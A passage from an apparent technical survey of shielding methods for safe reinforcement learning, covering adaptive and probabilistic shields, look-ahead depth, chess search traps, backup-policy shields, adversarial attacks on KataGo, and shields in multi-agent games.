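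d + 2Δ + Δ / (1 − γ_c),

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With a limit of 10, an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 20.2, about twice the limit.

Convergence proofs don't say how fast an agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning curves with and without shields in four kinds of task:

| Task | Result with a shield |
|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | No negative rewards, and usually faster learning |
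| Car driving around a block | No crashes and faster learning, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Same performance, without violating the rules on when to surface |
| Water tank | Same optimal policy as without a shield, reached much sooner |

A shielded agent doesn't spend time on moves that the shield already rules out. In the grid worlds, it could also learn from several moves at once. When an agent submitted a ranking of three moves and all were unsafe, it updated its values for those three and for the move that replaced them. But Krasowski and colleagues note that an unshielded agent may sometimes learn more about how the environment works by trying unsafe moves.

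The grid-world results also don't fully support the advice to penalise replaced moves. In the larger grid world, where the robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three moves and received no penalty found the optimal path. Agents that received a penalty, or proposed only one move per step, learned a worse one. The quadrotor results favoured a penalty, so the best choice probably depends on the task. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning or fail in other environments.

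### A shield that has to take risks to improve

All of this assumes that the shield can already identify dangerous moves. If it has to learn to do this from the agent's experience, safety and exploration conflict. A cautious shield blocks a move that the agent has never tried, because the data can't rule out a high risk. The agent then can't gather data on that move, so the shield may block it forever even if it is harmless.

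*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* doesn't face this conflict because it works with a fixed dataset. It guarantees with high probability that the learned policy is safe, but the agent can't collect more data to loosen the shield. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues adapted the method to agents that learn while they act. Their *adaptive shield* is initially based on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent counts the transitions it observes, and every 1,000 episodes the system re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

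The agent ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks a random move from all those available, so that the shield doesn't block its own improvement. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random moves to permitted ones, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. As a result, it missed more promising routes in two of the five test environments.

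Exploring without a shield can be dangerous. If one move in four were fatal in every state, an agent that picked at random on 5% of its steps would have a 72% chance of dying within 100 steps. But the shield probably offers little protection early in training. Almost every move looks unsafe at first, so the shield falls back on permitting all moves close to the safest one, which includes most moves when all look about equally bad.

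The environments involve avoiding another aircraft, passing a predator (an antlion), reaching goals among sinkholes, choosing between a safe and a risky road, and visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its chance of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | Shield updated every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
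|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity well | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

The shield mattered most at the crossroads and the gravity well. At the crossroads, the unshielded agent took the risky road, earning a reward of 9.57 with a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode. At the gravity well, it earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe, even though training had penalised violations. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 there at a risk of 4.5%. With the default adaptive shield, it earned less than half of that because the shield had to learn the probabilities. During training, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations as the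 shield with true probabilities in most environments.

No interval for updating the shield was best in every environment. Frequent updates severely reduced the reward in the antlion environment but raised it in the sinkhole environment. Each update changes which moves the agent can make, so a policy suited to the old shield may do badly under the new one. In three environments, the reward dropped after the first update and then recovered.

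In the aircraft environment, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield was meant to limit risk to 5% wherever possible. The agent needs a lot of data to learn the behaviour of another aircraft, which moves at random. Brorholt and colleagues found that assuming the worst about uncertain probabilities didn't always make the policy safer. The agent collects most of its data on the first tolerable route it finds, so the worst-case estimates make that route look safer than the alternatives. The cautious shield then keeps the agent on it, even if a safer route exists.

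### Training beside a slippery cliff

When the designer does have an accurate model, the agent can train under a strict shield from the start. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes such shields and connects them to standard training software. In one demonstration, the agent has to reach a goal on a grid by passing slippery tiles beside lava. On these tiles, it slips north or south with probability 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava.

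They trained agents with PPO under three conditions: without a shield, with a pre-shield that forbade any move with a risk above 1%, and with a pre-shield that set the limit at 0.1%. Each result is an average over five runs. Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, and it earned a high reward early in training with only a few falls. Some falls are expected because the limit applies to each move separately and is above zero. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

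More training might not have fixed this, because accepting some falls can maximise an agent's expected reward. Suppose the direct route carries a 2% risk of lava and a safe detour takes ten extra steps. The direct route has an expected reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is worth only 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the agent should take the risk. A large enough penalty for lava would reverse that preference, but it could also hurt performance. In the smaller grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe moves never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded agent did.

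## How far ahead must a shield look when there is an opponent?

On the slippery cliff, the shield had a complete model of the grid, so it could rate each move by everything that might follow. Many shields check only the next step, so they can allow a move that does no immediate harm but leaves only bad replies later.

### Traps in chess

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) gives a chess example in which Black is in check and can either move the king to the corner or advance the g-pawn. A search two moves deep, counting each player's turn as one move, chooses the king move, which loses nothing immediately. But White can then push a pawn that traps Black's rook. Black can delay the loss with a bishop check but eventually has to give up a queen and a rook for White's queen. A search eight moves deep finds the g-pawn advance, which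 prevents this.

The extreme case is a forced checkmate. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a *level-k search trap* if the player who has just moved into it loses by force within k further moves. A level-1 trap allows checkmate on the next move, and a level-3 trap allows mate in two. (Their formal definition counts only the winner's moves, but their experiments count both players'.)

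In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 moves, counting both sides, contained a trap of level 5 or lower. A position counts if at least one legal move allows a quick forced mate, even if a grandmaster would be unlikely to play it. Traps that lose material or position instead of the game are more common. In another set of 50 grandmaster games, 52% had at least one position where searches two and eight moves deep disagreed significantly about the value of the best move.

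The method of looking ahead matters as well as the depth. Ramanujan and colleagues tested UCT, a search that samples many continuations, concentrates on the promising ones and averages the results. It scores moves from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a move into a trap should score −1. For one level-5 trap, UCT gave the losing move −0.066 and the move it ranked highest −0.056. Even when it started inside such a trap and examined ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needed, its score stayed above −0.15. The average is misleading because the opponent wins only by finding the right reply at each turn, and most sampled continuations don't include those replies. Leela Chess Zero uses a descendant of this search guided by a strong network, so the result doesn't apply directly to modern engines. Still, shields that estimate risk by averaging over sampled futures could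 underestimate traps in the same way.

In the chess study, Stockfish could find such traps when it labelled moves, but the blunder predictor has to recognise them without searching.

### The price of looking further

Yang and colleagues measured the overhead of extra look-ahead for a probabilistic logic shield in Pacman. To look N steps ahead, the shield needs a sensor for every cell within N steps of the agent, and its compiled circuit must cover the possible sequences of moves.

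| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds per evaluation | Normalised violations | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | Not reported | Not reported |

The second step reduced violations by 0.17 and the third by only 0.08, while each made the circuit eight or nine times larger. The fourth made it another 45 times larger. Training with the four-step shield would take about 190 days if each of the 600,000 training steps needed a separate evaluation. That probably explains the missing results.

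An earlier paper, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021), avoided building a model by running the game itself. It defined 43 safety properties for Atari games, such as not losing a life or not overheating a gun, and tested agents from the leading training methods of the time. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four held for every agent.

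The shield copies the game emulator's state and tries out the next few steps. It forbids a move if no continuation stays safe up to the chosen depth, and lets the agent play its preferred move among the rest. If no move has a safe continuation, the agent plays its original choice. With 18 possible moves, a search five steps deep covers up to 18^5 sequences, or about 1.9 million. In practice, the shield first tries the agent's own plan and explores alternatives only if that plan fails.

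A five-step shield was enough for every property whose violations result from very recent moves. For instance, an agent in the game Assault can always prevent overheating by not firing the next shot. But one of the two agents given a shield violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without it. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with its depth.

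Another advantage of this shield over one in chess is that it needs to find only one safe continuation, because once an Atari game has started, the emulator responds to each move in a fixed way. Against an opponent, the agent needs a safe answer to every reply, so one line in which the opponent cooperates does not show that a move is safe.

### Shielding whole routines

A shield can cover a longer period without searching it by estimating the safety of a whole routine, or option. Ascari and colleagues published this approach, which applies the conditioning formula to options, in November 2026. They tested it in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where the agent had four options, each taking it to the next crossing in one direction. Half of the episodes took place at school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest route to the goal.

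On one of the two maps, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 instead of making the one it had chosen. A one-step shield lets the agent walk right up to a pedestrian because the cell in between is empty. When the agent then tries to turn away, it has a 30% chance of continuing straight into the pedestrian. A shield that rates the whole trip to the crossing can rule out that street at the start.

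Averaged over ten training runs, the option shield reduced violations on this map by 75% compared with the one-step shield. With a safety estimate trained in advance, the reduction was 98%, although that figure presumably leaves out any violations during that training. Both shields let the agent reach an almost optimal policy. The agent with the option shield also chooses among different moves, which could account for some of the reduction. But options alone don't explain it, because an agent with the same options and a penalty for violations still committed about five times as many as the agent that learned its safety estimate during training.

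On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so the two shields can't be compared there. Ascari and colleagues supplied the options by hand, assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and used only one simulated city. An option in chess would be a plan of several moves, and the opponent could disrupt it after the first move.

### Relying on a backup policy

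A shield can also permit a move if the agent could still avoid a violation afterwards. *RECREG*, published in October 2026, trains one policy to pursue reward and a separate backup policy to avoid violations. Before each move, the shield estimates how likely a violation would be if the agent made the proposed move and the backup policy chose every move after that. If the risk is below the limit for that step, the agent makes the proposed move. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the move instead.

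The limits for each step must add up to no more than the overall limit. For a task of 100 steps with an overall limit of 5%, each step could have a limit of 0.05%. For a task with no fixed end, *RECREG* suggests a series that gives about 61% of the total to the first step, 15% to the second and less to each later one.

According to its main theorem, the total risk then stays within the overall limit if the backup policy alone would keep it there from the start. The theorem seems to leave out the backup policy's initial risk. Suppose the overall limit is 5% and the limit for each of the first two moves is 2%. The shield rejects the agent's first move, and the backup policy replaces it with one that carries an immediate 4.9% risk. If the agent survives and the shield permits a second move with a 1.9% risk, the total is about 6.7%. The bound would hold if the backup policy's initial risk also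 counted towards the 5%.

*RECREG* compares its shield with the budget shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, in which the agent declares a risk budget for every possible next state. Both shields had access to the true transition probabilities.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG safety | RECREG return | Budget shield safety | Budget shield return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
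| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

Each shield fell slightly short of the requirement in one environment, by no more than the margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, even though the budget shield allows the best safe policy in theory. Choosing a budget for every next state makes the agent's task harder to learn.

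When the agent has only screen images, RECREG uses a learned model of the game. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) had already combined such a model with a backup policy and with networks that estimate the danger beyond the simulated steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, one of RECREG's rules required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned a higher return than the other methods tested and had a low violation rate.

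RECREG's guarantees assume that some fixed number of steps is enough to reveal any excessive risk. That is reasonable for a car, because a car that can no longer stop in time will soon hit something. In chess, the only obvious limit of this kind is the length of the game.

### Average and worst-case opponents

Both methods learn to estimate a move's risk from the environment's past behavior, but an opponent may behave differently once the agent relies on that estimate.

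Suppose move X loses only if the opponent finds one particular reply out of 20, while move Y carries a 10% risk whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent that replies at random, X carries a 5% risk, so a shield based on average behaviour ranks it as safer than Y. Against the worst possible opponent, X always loses, so a worst-case shield ranks Y as safer. If the opponent actually moves at random, the worst-case shield therefore favours the riskier move.

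The shielding software of Pranger and Könighofer can compute shields for either the average or the worst-case behaviour of another agent. For average behaviour, the model assigns a probability to each of the other agent's moves, as it does to slipping on a tile. For the worst case, the model is a *stochastic game*, in which the other agent always makes the most harmful move available, while chance events such as slipping keep their probabilities. This combines the safety game used for a classical hard shield with the probabilities used in later shields.

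A June 2026 demonstration of the worst-case version used a small grid where another agent patrols and can catch the learner. The learner received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. The shield allowed only moves that carried no risk of capture, even if the patroller left its route to chase the learner. Over five runs, the shielded learner quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. The unshielded learner never learned to avoid the patroller well. Its reward stayed low, and captures continued throughout training.

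Pranger and Könighofer see this as a benefit of worst-case computation, since the agent could concentrate on its task instead of learning how to escape. But they compared the worst-case shield only with no shield, and the patroller followed a fixed route. A shield with an accurate model of that route might have been just as safe and left the agent more freedom. A better test would be to train agents under both shields and then let the patroller deviate from its route.

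Worst-case shields are also hard to scale beyond small environments because the software lists every state explicitly. In chess, a worst-case shield would have to search like an engine, and a learned risk model is meant to avoid that search.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Any learned risk model makes some errors, and an opponent can steer the game towards positions where they occur. Suppose a shield lets through a losing move in one position out of 1,000. In a 40-move game against an opponent that doesn't seek out such positions, the agent has about a 4% chance of meeting one.

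An opponent that can predict the agent's replies does much better. Prediction is easy if the opponent has a copy of the agent and the agent always plays the same move in a given position, as all three rules in the chess study do. With 30 moves to choose from at each turn, the opponent can reach 900 different positions in two turns. If errors are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one of those positions contains an error. In three turns the opponent can reach 27,000 positions, and an error is almost certain.

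*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack on KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. KataGo is open source and plays far better than any human. The adversary trained only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders that a person would not make.

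Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. They blocked this with a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The rule was in effect a small hard shield, and it worked as intended. They then trained a new adversary against the protected program, and it found an unrelated weakness in how KataGo evaluates large ring-shaped groups of stones. The new adversary won all 1,048 games when the protected program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of games against the original KataGo when that program examined 10 million positions per move.

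Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own practice of adding examples of the attack to its training data. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised the adversary's win rate from zero to 92%.

The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program beat the earlier adversaries almost every time. A new adversary, which had used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked, still won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. Attacking the program when it searched more positions took more computing power, so the defence gave some protection. The third defence replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, which also had the same weakness. People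 who have seen the trick can easily learn to avoid it.

These experiments attacked KataGo, which is a player, rather than a risk model used as a shield. But the obvious way to repair a risk model is to have the oracle label its latest mistakes and then retrain it, which closely resembles the second defence. This would probably fix the known mistakes and leave others for a new opponent to find. The blunder predictor in the chess study is probably easier to exploit than KataGo, since it trained on far less data and doesn't search. A soft shield that samples its moves from the reweighted policy would be harder to predict, but an opponent could still aim for positions where the shielded policy often blunders.

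### Shields among several agents

Other agents are not always hostile. Chatterji and Acar gave probabilistic logic shields to agents in games like the stag hunt, where "safe" means following a rule the designer chose, such as a rule to cooperate.

In their stag hunt, each player earns 5 if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone receives a penalty. In the centipede game, players take turns to continue or stop. The shared pot grows with every turn, but whoever stops takes slightly more than half. They also tested a grid version of the stag hunt, where the safe alternative is gathering plants. The table shows average rewards late in training when both players had a shield or neither did.

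| Game | No shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, per round | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Centipede, per game | 42.4 | 100.5 |
| Stag hunt on a grid, weak shield | 13.7 | 68.5 |
| Stag hunt on a grid, strong shield | 13.7 | 386.9 |

The weak shield on the grid encouraged cooperation only when both players were near a stag, while the strong one encouraged it everywhere. The pair caught an average of 77 stags per episode with the strong shield, 13 with the weak one, and almost none without a shield.

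These gains depend on the other player. The shield in the simple stag hunt rates hunting a hare as completely unsafe, so conditioning becomes a veto and the agent always hunts the stag. A self-interested partner would join in, since its reward would be 5 instead of 2. A hostile one could hunt hares every round, and the shielded agent would be penalized each time.

Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some of the players in a five-player public goods game. Each player can keep a coin or contribute it to a pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among all five. The shielded players always contributed. When the multiplier was between 1 and 5, cooperation and average reward rose with the number of shielded players. Unshielded players cooperated more when they shared network parameters with shielded ones.

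But the average can rise even when shielded players lose. With a multiplier of 2.5, suppose only one player has a shield and the other four keep their coins. The pot grows to 2.5 coins, and each player receives half a coin. The unshielded players finish with 1.5 coins each, and the shielded one with 0.5, half of what it would have had without the shield.
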